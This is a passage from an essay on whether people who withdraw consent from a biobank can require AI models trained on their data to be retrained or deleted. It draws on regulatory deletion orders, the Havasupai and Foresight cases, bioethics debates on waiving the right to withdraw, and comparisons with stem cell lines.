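Clarifai, the company that had received the photos, deleted them anyway, along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, it confirmed the deletion to the FTC and a member of Congress in April 2026, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models or whether versions of them still existed elsewhere.

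### Wrongly obtained data and withdrawn consent

All these companies obtained or used people's data without proper permission. Ruth's centre had permission when the university trained its model, so the precedent is much weaker here.

Regulators order companies to destroy models partly to stop them from profiting from breaking the law. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the deletion in the Alipay order takes away the asset a developer hopes to make money from. Hutson and colleagues add that companies have little reason to avoid unlawful collection if they can keep the benefit in their models. The university has no unlawful gain to give up, and punishing it would only deter people from asking volunteers for scans.

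The Everalbum order is the closest to a case of withdrawal, because people who deactivate an account are in effect leaving. Everalbum had to delete their photos because it had promised to do so. But the order covered models built with any Ever users' photos, including those of people who had stayed. It therefore doesn't establish that a person who leaves can require a company to delete a model it built properly.

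Supporters of the removal view might find more help in the Kurbo settlement, which let the companies keep a child's data if a parent later agreed. Later consent could thus make it acceptable to hold data that the companies should never have collected, which suggests that consent matters after collection as well as at the time. If so, perhaps withdrawing consent should make it unacceptable to keep using data that were collected properly. As the FTC describes it, however, the exception covered only the children's data, not the algorithms.

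The orders answer one practical doubt, since regulators have treated a model as something a company made from people's data, which may have to be deleted along with the data, and at least one company reported destroying its models as ordered. The orders also suggest how a lawful project could become wrongful. If the centre had told Ruth that withdrawal would end every use of her scan, including in models, and the university knowingly carried on, the university's conduct would begin to resemble Everalbum's broken promise.

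The hospital is harder to fault. The EDPB expects an organisation that runs someone else's model to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it on unlawfully processed data. A check before downloading the Alzheimer's model would have found nothing wrong, because Ruth did not withdraw her consent until two years later.

### One withdrawal against thousands of contributions

Critics of the removal view object that one volunteer could destroy what 40,000 others helped to build. Hutson and colleagues write that even if one person's data among billions of training items were unlawful, deleting the whole model would be extreme and arguably disproportionate. The EDPB likewise tells regulators to consider the gravity of the infringement, the risk to people, the volume of data involved and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. Ruth's case involves one scan and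 no infringement, so the objection to destroying the model is even stronger.

However, the fourth step of the argument doesn't require anyone to destroy the model. The university could train a replacement on the other 40,000 scans, which would keep everything those volunteers contributed. Destruction becomes an issue only if the university can't or won't do this. The EDPB also allows regulators to consider retraining when they decide whether ordering a model's deletion would be proportionate.

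Retraining after every withdrawal would still be impractical. If 4,000 of the 40,001 volunteers left over ten years, the university would have to retrain the model about 400 times a year. Hutson and colleagues discuss a proposal to handle requests in batches, every few months or once a year. With annual updates, the university would retrain ten times in the decade instead of 4,000. If withdrawals came at a steady rate, a volunteer would wait six months on average for her influence on the model to disappear, and never much more than a year.

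European law may not allow such a long wait. Article 7 sets no deadline for acting on a withdrawal, but Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". Organisations normally have one month to tell a person what they have done about a request, and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. Hutson and colleagues think regulators might tolerate a reasonable delay for technical reasons, and suggest lawmakers may need to permit periodic updates explicitly.

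Supporters who accept a delay also compromise on principle, because if Ruth's licence ended in March, the university has no licence in April, whatever its training schedule. They could compare the delay to a notice period, which gives the other side time to make arrangements even though the agreement is over, but the comparison works only if the delay has a fixed end.

With batching, the removal view comes close to prospective exclusion, but it adds two duties. The university must not start the new version from the old weights, and it must stop using the old version once the new one is ready.

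### Money and energy

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing time and electricity. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) lists this among the main obstacles to applying data protection principles to such systems. Biega and Finck wrote that developers had no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without "considerable economic and environmental costs".

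Retraining can cost almost nothing for a small medical model and an enormous sum for a large language model, though cheaper methods than full retraining may reduce the cost. Many developers also replace their models regularly for other reasons. If the university was going to train a new version next spring anyway, leaving out the people who have withdrawn adds only the work of filtering the data. Retraining is an extra cost when a developer would otherwise have kept its old model for years or built on its weights.

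Letting cost decide whether Ruth has a claim at all would be odd, though. A developer could then escape the duty by building a model so large that nobody could afford to retrain it, and contributors to the most powerful systems would have the weakest rights. Cost is a better reason for choosing a slower or less complete remedy. It also gives developers a reason to estimate the expense before promising contributors that they can withdraw at any time.

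### Patients who rely on the model

The hospital's doctors may use the Alzheimer's estimates to decide who needs further tests. If the hospital switches off its model the day after Ruth withdraws, another patient could miss a diagnosis. The EDPB lists access to better healthcare among the interests regulators may consider when they assess the use of an AI model.

Replacing the model avoids most of this harm. The university can train a new version while the hospital keeps using the old one. The hospital can then adapt the new version to its own scanners and test it before switching, so patients are never without a working model. Ruth has to accept some further use of her scan in the meantime, but most supporters of the removal view could probably agree to this, since the delay is temporary and protects patients.

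The new version might be slightly less accurate. Biega and Finck describe evidence from many kinds of system that adding data brings diminishing returns, so losing a few hundred scans out of 40,001 should usually matter little. They also cite studies in which reducing the data affected some demographic groups more than others. If only 300 of the volunteers came from one ethnic minority and half of them withdrew, the average accuracy might barely change while patients from that minority received noticeably worse estimates. The university would need to test the new model separately for such groups, and might have to recruit more volunteers before it could safely stop using the old one.

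Replacement can also fail because nobody still has the other scans. Teams that use UK Biobank, for instance, lose the data when their project closes, while the model remains. If Ruth withdrew after that, somebody would have to regain access to 40,000 scans and find the original training program, possibly after the team had broken up. Otherwise the hospital would have to choose between keeping a model still influenced by her data and taking it away from patients. A biobank that meant to offer removal would need to arrange at the outset for someone to be able to retrain the model.

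## The view that withdrawal should end exposure and harm

If the university team has lost access to the other 40,000 scans, it can't retrain the Alzheimer's model to exclude Ruth's. Supporters of the protection view would question whether it needs to, because they care about whether the existing model could still expose or harm her. If a stranger could use it to learn something about her brain or health, somebody has to prevent that, even if the model counts as finished work. If nobody could, the university may keep the model even though her data still influences it. The protection view is therefore stricter than the future-use view about models that can reveal personal information, and more lenient than the removal view about models that can't.

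### The 2005 debate about stored samples

Bioethicists were discussing a similar question about blood and tissue in 2005, when Eriksson and Helgesson published an article on the potential harms of biobank research. Melham and colleagues cite it for the point that a biobank participant faces no risk of "direct physical harm". The remaining danger is to privacy. *Ethical aspects of human biobanks*, a systematic review, describes a widespread fear that insurers and employers will obtain personal details.

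On the protection view, if the danger is disclosure, the obvious way to end it is to anonymise the sample so that disclosure is impossible. The participant then has nothing to fear from the sample, and it is hard to say what withdrawing it would add.

Helgesson and Johnsson's *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* (2005) starts from a similar observation, that research on samples differs in important respects from research on people, so participants don't obviously deserve the same rights in both. Helgesson and Johnsson also found no explicit argument for a right to withdraw samples in the guidelines they studied. They nevertheless concluded that participants should have this right, because they judged the arguments against it inconclusive and thought that autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in medical research together provided sufficient reason for it.

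Only one of those four considerations, privacy, is mainly about exposure. Autonomy concerns who gets to decide, and a person can be denied that decision even if no one learns anything about her. Personal integrity is roughly the idea that some things are so closely tied to a person that others need her permission to touch them. Many people feel this way about their blood, even when the sample doesn't carry their name. Trust could also suffer if volunteers who were told they could withdraw at any time discovered that they could do so only until their names were removed.

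Eriksson and Helgesson's point concerned the risks to a participant. Helgesson and Johnsson's conclusion rests partly on reasons that would apply even if she faced no risk. The protection view requires Eriksson and Helgesson's point and also the claim that, once the risk is gone, the other reasons are too weak to oblige anyone to act.

### A model that gives nothing away

That claim is most plausible for a model like Ruth's, if the model is anonymous in the sense that nobody can recover her scan from the weights, even roughly, or work out from its answers that she was among the volunteers or whether she later fell ill. Ruth then can't complain that the model reveals her secrets. She could still object to being part of it, but her part is a tiny change to numbers that no one can trace to her.

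The sensible test of "nothing about her" is to compare what people can learn about Ruth from this model with what they could have learned from a model trained without her. If Ruth has another scan next year, her doctor can run it through the model to estimate her risk. But the doctor would have learned practically the same thing if she had never volunteered, because the model relies on a pattern common to thousands of brains. Counting this as exposure would make the protection view unworkable, since doctors can use almost any medical knowledge to learn something about a patient.

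On this view, measures that leave Ruth's influence in the weights can be enough. One is output suppression. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on posts from a health forum, and the chatbot sometimes repeats one in which Ruth described her depression. The company could put a filter between the chatbot and its users that blocks the post. The weights would not change, but if the filter held up against people trying to get round it, nobody could read the post there. The filter would protect her only while the company controlled access to the weights, because anyone with a copy could run the chatbot without it. The company might also have to keep a record of what to block, which would itself contain information about Ruth.

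Strong privacy protection during training is the other main option. The best-known form is differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a model reveals. Unlike a filter, this protection stays with the weights when someone downloads them. It also protects every contributor from the start, whether or not they ask to withdraw.

Both measures have practical advantages over removal. The university would not need 40,000 old scans, patients could keep using the model, and the centre could delete Ruth's own scan immediately.

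This view also has the odd consequence that if the university had protected everyone properly from the start, Ruth's withdrawal would change nothing about the model. She would have the same protection as a volunteer who stayed. Supporters may see this as a strength, because people's privacy shouldn't depend on knowing that they can ask for it. But it turns a right to withdraw into a general duty to build safe models, and Ruth's own decision would affect only future training.

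The assurance may not last, either. CIOMS's doubts about anonymised datasets also apply to models, since a model that passes every test this year could fail a better one in five years. A university that relies on the protection view would have to keep testing and be ready to act on a bad result. If it had already posted the weights online, it might have no way to act.

### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Diabetes was common among them, and in 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began collecting members' blood to look for a genetic cause. The donors understood that their blood was for research on diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. A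 member of the tribe, Carletta Tilousi, found out in 2003 when she went to a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

Members of the tribe sued. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and to return the remaining blood samples. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the researchers had gone beyond what the members had consented to.

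Removing the donors' names would have done little to prevent these harms, because a published finding about schizophrenia among the Havasupai reflects on everyone in the tribe, including people who never gave blood. *Ethical aspects of human biobanks* warns that results can leave whole groups feeling stigmatised, so biobanks that study a particular ethnic group must take great care over what they publish.

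The migration research is a harder case for the protection view, because it disclosed no one's illness. According to the tribe's tradition, its people originated in the canyon. Research tracing their ancestors to Asia contradicts that, and a donor might well feel that scientists had used her blood against her people. Her complaint would be that someone else decided how her blood was used. That complaint would be just as strong if the researchers had kept every donor's identity secret. It is close to what Helgesson and Johnsson meant by autonomy and integrity.

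Supporters of the protection view could extend "harm" to cover stigma, and perhaps also the distress of serving a purpose one rejects. The first extension seems reasonable, but the second makes the protection view the same as the removal view. If simply being part of a project she objects to harms Ruth, then even a perfectly private model harms her as long as her data still influences it.

Anonymisation could even have made things worse. If the Arizona researchers had destroyed every link to the donors and the tribe, they could not have found the blood to return it. After training, a developer has nothing equivalent to return, because even if it sent the tribe a copy of the weights, it would still have its own.

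### Foresight

A more recent dispute in England concerned an AI model with much tighter security than most. Researchers at King's College London and University College London (UCL) developed Foresight to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (May 2025) announced that the team was training a national version on the records of 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records contained more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England, which runs England's health service, supplied the data under arrangements made for COVID-19 research.

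Nobody asked the 57 million people for consent, so they had none to withdraw. They could opt out in two ways, but neither kept a person's data out of the model completely.

- **The GP opt-out.** Patients can tell their general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) not to share their records for purposes other than care. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint about the project, confirms that the national collection of GP records made during the pandemic left these patients out. But as ZME Science reported, the opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries, which the researchers also used.
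- **The National Data Opt-Out.** This is meant to cover research and planning across the health service. NHS England did not apply it, because pandemic work was exempt. medConfidential accepts that the exemption was legitimate for such work, but notes that it would not justify the decision if Foresight turned out to be something else.

NHS England had replaced the names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers in the records with a code for each patient. That alone doesn't make people anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. Her record still contains the dates of the births, and because that combination is almost certainly unique, anyone who knows it can find everything else linked to her code. ZME Science quotes Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as saying that with rich health data it is "very hard" to be completely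 certain that nobody could identify a person.

The main protection was therefore the secure computer system where the work happened. Only approved researchers could use the data, and neither the records nor the trained model could leave the system. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the records or the model. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) adds that NHS staff had to check any results before they left the system, to make sure that no one could identify a patient from them. These safeguards provided most of what a supporter of the protection view could ask for.

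GPs still objected. In early June 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that GP data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train Foresight. This mattered to GPs partly because the partners in each practice decide how to share its patients' data and are legally accountable for it, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator.

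The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, objected to the purpose for which the data was used. She told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that patients must be able to trust that nobody is using their data "beyond what they've given permission for" (Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*). The GPs also wanted assurances about safeguards, but nobody had reported a leak, and tighter security would not have addressed her objection.

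NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It also told Digital Health News that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement behind the project. medConfidential searched the group's published minutes and found discussions of the wider COVID-19 research programme in June 2020 and July 2021, but nothing about Foresight, which began in 2023. Both accounts could be right, because the group may have reviewed an agreement for pandemic research without hearing that someone would train a generative model under it.

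Most of what is publicly known about later events comes from medConfidential, which is openly hostile to the project. Its post *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO accepted Foresight as a COVID-19 project and held NHS England responsible for the data, but found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The investigation report does not appear to be public. In September 2025, the ICO recorded in *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) that it had withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model.

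In an August 2026 preprint quoted by medConfidential, the researchers reported that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun to evaluate its predictions, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure system. The project was still on hold in late 2026, and according to medConfidential nobody had submitted it for approval.

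The rules on the pandemic GP data have since changed. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* describes a government instruction from February 2026 to share the data for research on other subjects, under certain conditions. The new purpose is research with consent. NHS England's *GP data for consented research service* limits this to approved studies and provides for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves. The change would not obviously help Foresight, since most of the 57 million people have never agreed to take part in a study.

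A model that nobody is using, kept in a system few people can access, exposes hardly anyone. On the protection view, the pause has therefore given patients nearly all the protection they could ask for, and NHS England has no reason to destroy the weights. A patient who thinks the training should never have happened would disagree, because the weights still contain what the model learned from her records and NHS England could lift the pause.

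### Relatives who never gave a sample

Ruth's centre holds her blood as well as her scan, and a model trained on DNA could expose people who have never heard of the centre. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* stresses that genomic data connect a person to a network of biological relatives who were not told about the research and did not consent to it.

For example, a common variant of the APOE gene, known as ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and passes one on to each child. If a model revealed that both of Ruth's copies were ε4, anyone who knew her family could also infer something about her son and brother, neither of whom has given a sample or signed a consent form. Her son must have at least one ε4 copy. Both her parents must have carried the variant, so the chance that her brother has at least one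 copy is 75% or higher.

The protection view handles these relatives better than the future-use and removal views, which both start from someone withdrawing consent. Ruth's son has no consent to withdraw. If exposure is what matters, he has a claim whether or not he signed anything, because the model could reveal something about him. Somebody should prevent that even if Ruth is happy for her own data to stay.

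Disagreements within a family are more difficult. The Stanford Law School article asks whose right should prevail if one sibling agrees to share genomic data and another requests deletion. Suppose Ruth's brother had also joined the biobank and wanted to remain. Even if the centre deleted all of Ruth's data, people could still infer a good deal about her DNA from his. If withdrawal had to end every possible exposure, Ruth or any of their cousins could force the centre to remove his data against his wishes. Under a more workable rule, her withdrawal would end whatever exposure her own data add, and the centre would protect the rest of the family by protecting everyone who stays.

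Removing Ruth's data from the model would not settle the matter either because, according to the article, family patterns can persist in the weights. Some of these would come from relatives who had also contributed data. Differential privacy protects less well against this, since it limits the influence of one person's record and several relatives' records may contain the same fact. Other patterns are not specific to any family. A model can learn from thousands of strangers' data that ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and a doctor who tests Ruth's brother can then apply that to him. This is ordinary medical knowledge, and he has no more claim to have it removed than Ruth has over her doctor's estimate.

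The article proposes giving collective rights priority over individual control, and governing what AI systems do with genomic data instead of requiring its complete erasure. This fits the way DNA is shared, but somebody would still have to decide who speaks for a family. The Havasupai had a tribal council, but Ruth's relatives, some of whom may be estranged, have no such body.

### Objecting to a purpose before training

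Defenders of the protection view can concede that the Havasupai and the English GPs had a complaint that privacy measures don't address, but still argue that withdrawal after the fact is a poor remedy. If one Havasupai donor had taken back her blood, the researchers could have reached the same conclusions about migration from everyone else's. If NHS England somehow removed one patient from Foresight, it would still have a model trained on records that GPs believed were for something else. An objection to a purpose is an objection to the whole project, so it should be put to people who can refuse or change the project, while they still can.

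Biobanks already have procedures for this, such as review by an ethics committee, and could add others. If the centre had told Ruth about the Alzheimer's project in advance, she could have asked it to leave her out. The centre would then have needed to delete only one line from a list of 40,001, whereas removing her influence afterwards could mean retraining the whole model.

This reply would be convincing if people could rely on the early checks. The Havasupai did not find out how their blood was being used until thirteen years after the first donors gave it, and the GPs' committee raised its concerns only after the researchers had announced Foresight to the press. Review seems to catch problems when it takes place. In June 2025 NHS England sent other pending projects from the same research programme to its independent data advisory group. medConfidential reports that the group did not support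 most of them, although the programme had already approved them.

When nobody carries out the check, people who object to the purpose need a remedy that applies to the whole project, such as the pause in England or the return of the blood in Arizona. Withdrawing one person's data, by whatever method, doesn't provide that.

A model's purpose can also change after training. When King's College London announced Foresight, the researchers were restricted to COVID-related work but were already exploring how to widen the model's scope. A patient might accept a model that predicts the effects of a pandemic but object to using the same model to plan psychiatric services. Defenders who want early objections would have to treat each new use of an existing model as a fresh decision and tell patients about it in time to object. But by then a patient's records would already have been used in training,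 so her objection would count only if someone had the power to refuse the new use for everybody.

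## The view that withdrawal can be limited by fair terms

Suppose Ruth's form had also said that she could withdraw completely at any time until 1 March, when the university would begin training its model. After that date the centre would still delete her scan and leave her out of later models, but the university would keep the model it had already trained. Suppose Ruth read this, thought it reasonable and signed, but changed her mind two years later.

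Supporters of the fair-terms view would let the model stay because Ruth agreed to that when she signed. Supporters of the future-use view would also let it stay, but because they count it as finished work. On the fair-terms view, if the centre had promised to have the model retrained without her data, it would have to do so even if the model was finished. The fair-terms view therefore depends on whether people can give up part of a right to withdraw in advance, and on what makes the terms fair.

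### Giving up the right in advance

Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that people may sometimes waive their right to withdraw. Chwang's example is a study of a drug, already known to be safe, that is meant to raise the level of oxygen in the blood. Each volunteer takes the drug and then wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. The drug is so expensive that if even a few volunteers took the clip off early, the researchers would have too few results to tell whether it worked, and they couldn't afford to start again. The study will therefore go ahead only if the volunteers promise to stay.

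Chwang argues that people can normally trade their rights for something they want more. Someone with a right to sleep late on Saturday can give it up by promising to help at a soup kitchen. Making a tenant who wants to leave in June pay the rest of a year's rent may look like coercion if one forgets that she signed the lease in January, and so may forcing a volunteer to keep the clip on if one forgets that the volunteer agreed to it. Chwang adds that the usual reason for a right to withdraw is respect for people's autonomy, and that this respect should extend to their choice to give the right up.

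Sarah Edwards had defended a weaker claim in *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005). She argued that researchers may attach conditions to withdrawal, because autonomy means more than acting on a whim and people who commit to a study can reasonably be expected to take that commitment seriously. In Ruth's case, the university might agree to remove her from the model, but only at its next planned update.

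G. Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer were more cautious in *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010), which asks what the right is for. They argued that it protects participants who know less than the researchers, who face uncertain outcomes they can't insure against, and whose bodies the research may invade, and that it helps the public trust research. How far the right should extend then depends on how many of these reasons apply. The research no longer involves Ruth's body, so that reason no longer applies. But she knows far less than the university about what a model might reveal or who might use it, and even the university can't be sure.

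In *Withdrawing from Research* (2011), Søren Holm questioned whether the right to withdraw should carry over unchanged from clinical trials to biobanks. Helgesson and Johnsson defended a right to withdraw stored samples, but concluded in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* that participants should be allowed to waive it in certain cases.

An ordinary permission is easier to take back than a waiver. Manson (2019), in *The ethics of biobanking*, compares a person's control over her samples and data to an owner's control over a camera. The owner can't order anyone to take photographs, but she decides who may borrow the camera, for what and for how long. Manson argues that biobank participants have a similar right and that broad consent respects it. In his example, though, the owner sees a storm warning after lending the camera and tells the borrower not to use it in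 the rain. An ordinary loan leaves her free to do that, so a borrower who needed to be certain of having the camera for a wedding would have to ask her to waive that freedom beforehand.

Chwang claims only that such agreements are sometimes acceptable. Because a waiver can't be undone, he wants stronger evidence than usual that the person means it. He distinguishes a waiver from selling oneself into slavery partly because the volunteer gives up only a few freedoms, and only until the study ends. Ruth's waiver would cause her much less discomfort than a finger clip, but it has no natural end. The university could run the model for twenty years, and people who had downloaded it could run it for longer.

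### The case against allowing waivers

Terrance McConnell replied to this argument in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010). He understands an inalienable right as one that the holder's consent alone does not permit others to infringe. A volunteer may promise to keep the clip on, and it may even be wrong of her to break that promise, but the researcher must take it off if she asks, despite her earlier signature.

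This is very persuasive when the alternative is to hold someone's finger in a clip by force. It is less clearly right for Ruth, because the university can keep her to the agreement without doing anything to her. McConnell's position protects her only if keeping the model infringes a right she still has, and people who hold the future-use view deny that it does.

A more practical worry is that if biobanks could ask people to waive the right to withdraw, they might all do so, leaving no biobank for people who want to help research but keep that right. Chwang discusses a similar example that the philosopher Russell Hardin took from John Stuart Mill. Workers might like the option of working ten hours a day for extra pay. But if the law lets each of them agree to ten hours, employers may soon demand ten hours from everyone for the old daily wage. The workers could be better off if nobody were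 allowed to agree.

Chwang doubts that this would happen in medical research, because volunteers have more bargaining power than researchers. Most can live comfortably without joining a study, while researchers struggle to recruit enough people and often have to offer incentives. He allows exceptions for patients whose last hope is an experimental treatment and for people who take part in trials for a living. He also admits that his evidence is only indirect. His argument is reasonable for Ruth, who could easily have refused. It would be much weaker for someone whose employer, bank or only local hospital wanted her data for AI training.

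Surveys suggest that many people value the right to withdraw, though support varies by place. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* (2013), 62.6% of patients wanted the option to withdraw at any time. The same article cites 71.2% support for a right to withdraw in a survey of Albertans, but only 28.8% support for withdrawing blood samples among 600 Egyptian patients. These figures don't settle the dispute, since a person can want a right and also want to be free to bargain with it.

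### Consent as a fair transaction

If waivers are sometimes acceptable, their terms have to be fair. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer give the best-developed account of what fair terms involve. *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science* (Kaaya, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, applies their work to biobanks.

Miller and Wertheimer were responding to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose 1986 account is still the standard one in bioethics. For Faden and Beauchamp, consent makes research permissible only if the participant intends to authorise it, substantially understands what she is authorising and is substantially free from other people's control. Miller and Wertheimer accept this as a description of informed consent. They deny that it settles when somebody else may act on what a person has agreed to, and offer several everyday cases as evidence. Kaaya retells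 these two, among others:

- The head of a university department tells a meeting that he will appoint a certain candidate unless anyone objects. One member is daydreaming and says nothing. She hasn't intentionally authorised anything, but he may go ahead.
- A researcher hides the risks of a trial from a patient, fearing that she would refuse. She has already learned about them elsewhere, understands them and agrees. Her consent meets all of Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, yet it seems wrong for the researcher to rely on it.

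Both cases depend on whether the person who relied on the consent had dealt fairly with the person who gave it. In research, fairness usually requires researchers to provide accurate information that ordinary people can find and understand, without misleading omissions. Participants have duties too, such as making a reasonable effort to learn what they are agreeing to. Researchers must do more as the risks rise, and in a dangerous trial they may have to check that each participant has understood.

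This helps biobanks with a problem that is almost insoluble on Faden and Beauchamp's account, which is that nobody can understand a study before it has been designed. Kaaya concludes that broad consent can still justify research if the institution is honest about what it knows, including what withdrawal will achieve. A disclosed limit on withdrawal could be binding for the same reason. Ruth would need a fair chance to learn that after 1 March she could not get her scan out of the model, and that other people might use the model in ways the centre could not predict, but she wouldn't need to know how training adjusts weights.

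However, this reasoning has a gap. Miller and Wertheimer explain when researchers may proceed with someone who appears to agree, but a waiver allows them to proceed against the wishes of someone who is now objecting. If the daydreamer speaks up the next morning, before the department head has made the offer, he can apologise to her and reconsider. It would be odd for him to insist that her silence had bound her. A fair procedure for obtaining a waiver should therefore probably be stricter than one for obtaining consent, much as Chwang thinks.

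### Whether fairness can replace understanding

Lynn Jansen (2020) objects that a researcher can behave perfectly and still fail to obtain informed consent. In one of her cases, which Kaaya describes, a transcription error in the consent documents prevents the participant from giving valid consent, though the investigator has done nothing wrong. For Jansen, the investigator's good conduct means he isn't to blame, but it doesn't show that the participant agreed.

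Suppose a printing error had removed the paragraph about 1 March from Ruth's copy of the form. The university would have trained the model in good faith, without deceiving her. But once the error came to light, it would be hard to tell Ruth that she had accepted a limit she had never seen. Jansen's objection is therefore stronger against waivers than against consent in general, because a waiver is useful only when the two sides later disagree.

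But requiring real understanding would have drastic consequences. Kaaya cites a 2021 review of clinical trials by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, in which the share of participants who understood the risks ranged from 7% to 100% across studies. Research ethicists seem to tolerate poor understanding. When Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) asked ethicists about biobank donors, at least 70% agreed on which facts were essential. After learning that a third of donors had not adequately understood those facts, half of the ethicists were still willing to include those donors.

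Miller and Wertheimer answer that institutions should protect people who don't understand everything. Diners can safely eat in a restaurant without inspecting the kitchen, because somebody else inspects it. Mortgage customers can't follow every clause, so regulators should prevent lenders from exploiting them. The 2008 mortgage crisis showed what can happen when regulators fail. On this account, Ruth's waiver would be fair partly because an ethics committee had considered whether the university needed it and refused anything harsher.

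James Taylor (2013) complains that Miller and Wertheimer never say exactly what fairness is. Kaaya replies that courts and committees judge fairness every day without a complete theory of it. That is true, but they usually work from precedents, and there are still few for AI training.

Participants may not think of the consent form as a contract. *The research relationship* (2025), a study of UK Biobank participants, found that people saw consent as the "opening act" of a continuing relationship and expected the biobank to take responsibility for decisions about research. The researchers concluded that keeping up this relationship matters more than the exact wording people sign at recruitment. If they are right, a biobank that relied on a paragraph from ten years ago and had not mentioned it since would disappoint its participants, even if the paragraph was clear.

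### The comparison with stem cell lines

Medicine already has a material, pluripotent stem cells, that people can copy without limit and can rarely recall. These cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, and researchers can make them from an adult's skin or blood. Because they keep dividing, a single donation can become a cell line that laboratories share for decades. In *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research*, Lewis and Holm (2026) argue that a right to withdraw is difficult to apply to these lines because researchers can expand them indefinitely, send them all over the world and turn them into many derivatives. Holm is the philosopher who raised doubts about withdrawal from biobanks in 2011.

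Lewis and Holm conclude that consent and governance designed specifically for pluripotent stem cells could offer an alternative to withdrawal, according to *RE Bulletin Feb 2026 Issue 51* (2026), a research ethics newsletter from the National University of Singapore. This approach would give donors closer oversight of the research and protect scientists from sudden disruption.

Other writers on stem cells would give donors more ongoing control. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (2024), on small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, recommends letting donors withdraw as new applications arise. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research* (2026) accepts that withdrawal has little effect once a cell line has spread between laboratories, but warns against treating the line as a simple extension of the original sample. Being able to trace cells to a donor doesn't mean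 that she agreed to uses she could not have foreseen.

A third approach is to be more selective about donors. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024) discusses structures that scientists grow from stem cells to resemble early embryos. A skin donor might be happy with most research but not want her cells used to make eggs or sperm. The article suggests that it would be simplest to accept donations only from people willing to give unrestricted consent. This avoids later disputes, but donors must then agree to every use or not donate.

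An Australian project shows how a fixed deadline for withdrawal can work for the person who signs the consent form but fail someone else whose cells are used. Public cord blood banks store blood that mothers donate from their newborns' umbilical cords. *Identification and Re-consent of Existing Cord Blood Donors* describes how researchers asked mothers for new consent to make stem cell lines from some of this blood. The researchers chose donations less than ten years old so that they could still find the mothers. The form made each mother responsible for telling her child about the use of the cells once the child reached maturity. By then the withdrawal period would be long over and the cells extremely difficult to trace, so the child would have no chance to object.

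Copied weights resemble cell lines in the features that Lewis and Holm stress. Anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly, send it abroad and train new models from it, as the hospital did. In some respects weights are even harder to recall, because a stranger can download a model in minutes without giving a name. Cell lines have to be delivered alive to a laboratory with freezers and trained staff, so somebody usually has a record of where they went.

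The comparison is weaker in other ways. A cell line comes from one donor and carries nearly her whole genome. If she withdraws, researchers lose the line and can't make another like it without her, so they have a strong reason to ask for a waiver. The university needs Ruth much less, because it can train a very similar model on the other 40,000 scans if it still has them. But a cell line can reveal far more about its donor than a typical Alzheimer's model could about Ruth, so the donor has a stronger reason to refuse a waiver.

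Also, many companies keep their models' weights on their own computers and let customers send questions over the internet. A company that can replace its only copy has no copies to recall from others, so the argument from stem cells doesn't apply. If the university had kept its weights private, it could still have asked Ruth for a waiver, but it would have needed another reason, such as the cost of retraining.

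### What two biobanks led donors to expect

Whether terms are fair depends on what people take them to mean, and a document can mislead readers even when a lawyer finds nothing wrong with it. Kaaya's *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025), whose subtitle calls withdrawal "a weak right wrapped in empty promises", investigates this in consent documents from one Finnish and one German biobank.

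The method comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who noticed that people understand more than a speaker literally says because they assume the speaker is being truthful, relevant and informative enough. If a host tells a guest that there is milk in the fridge, the guest assumes it is fit to drink. If a biobank tells donors that it will delete their data when they withdraw, most will assume it means all the data, because they would expect it to mention any exceptions.

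Kaaya compared what each biobank told donors about withdrawal with the relevant laws, guidelines and policies, and worked out what a reader without legal training would probably conclude. An earlier study of the same documents tested whether statements were true. This time Kaaya asked whether they were consistent with the rules, because an institution can promise more than the law requires.

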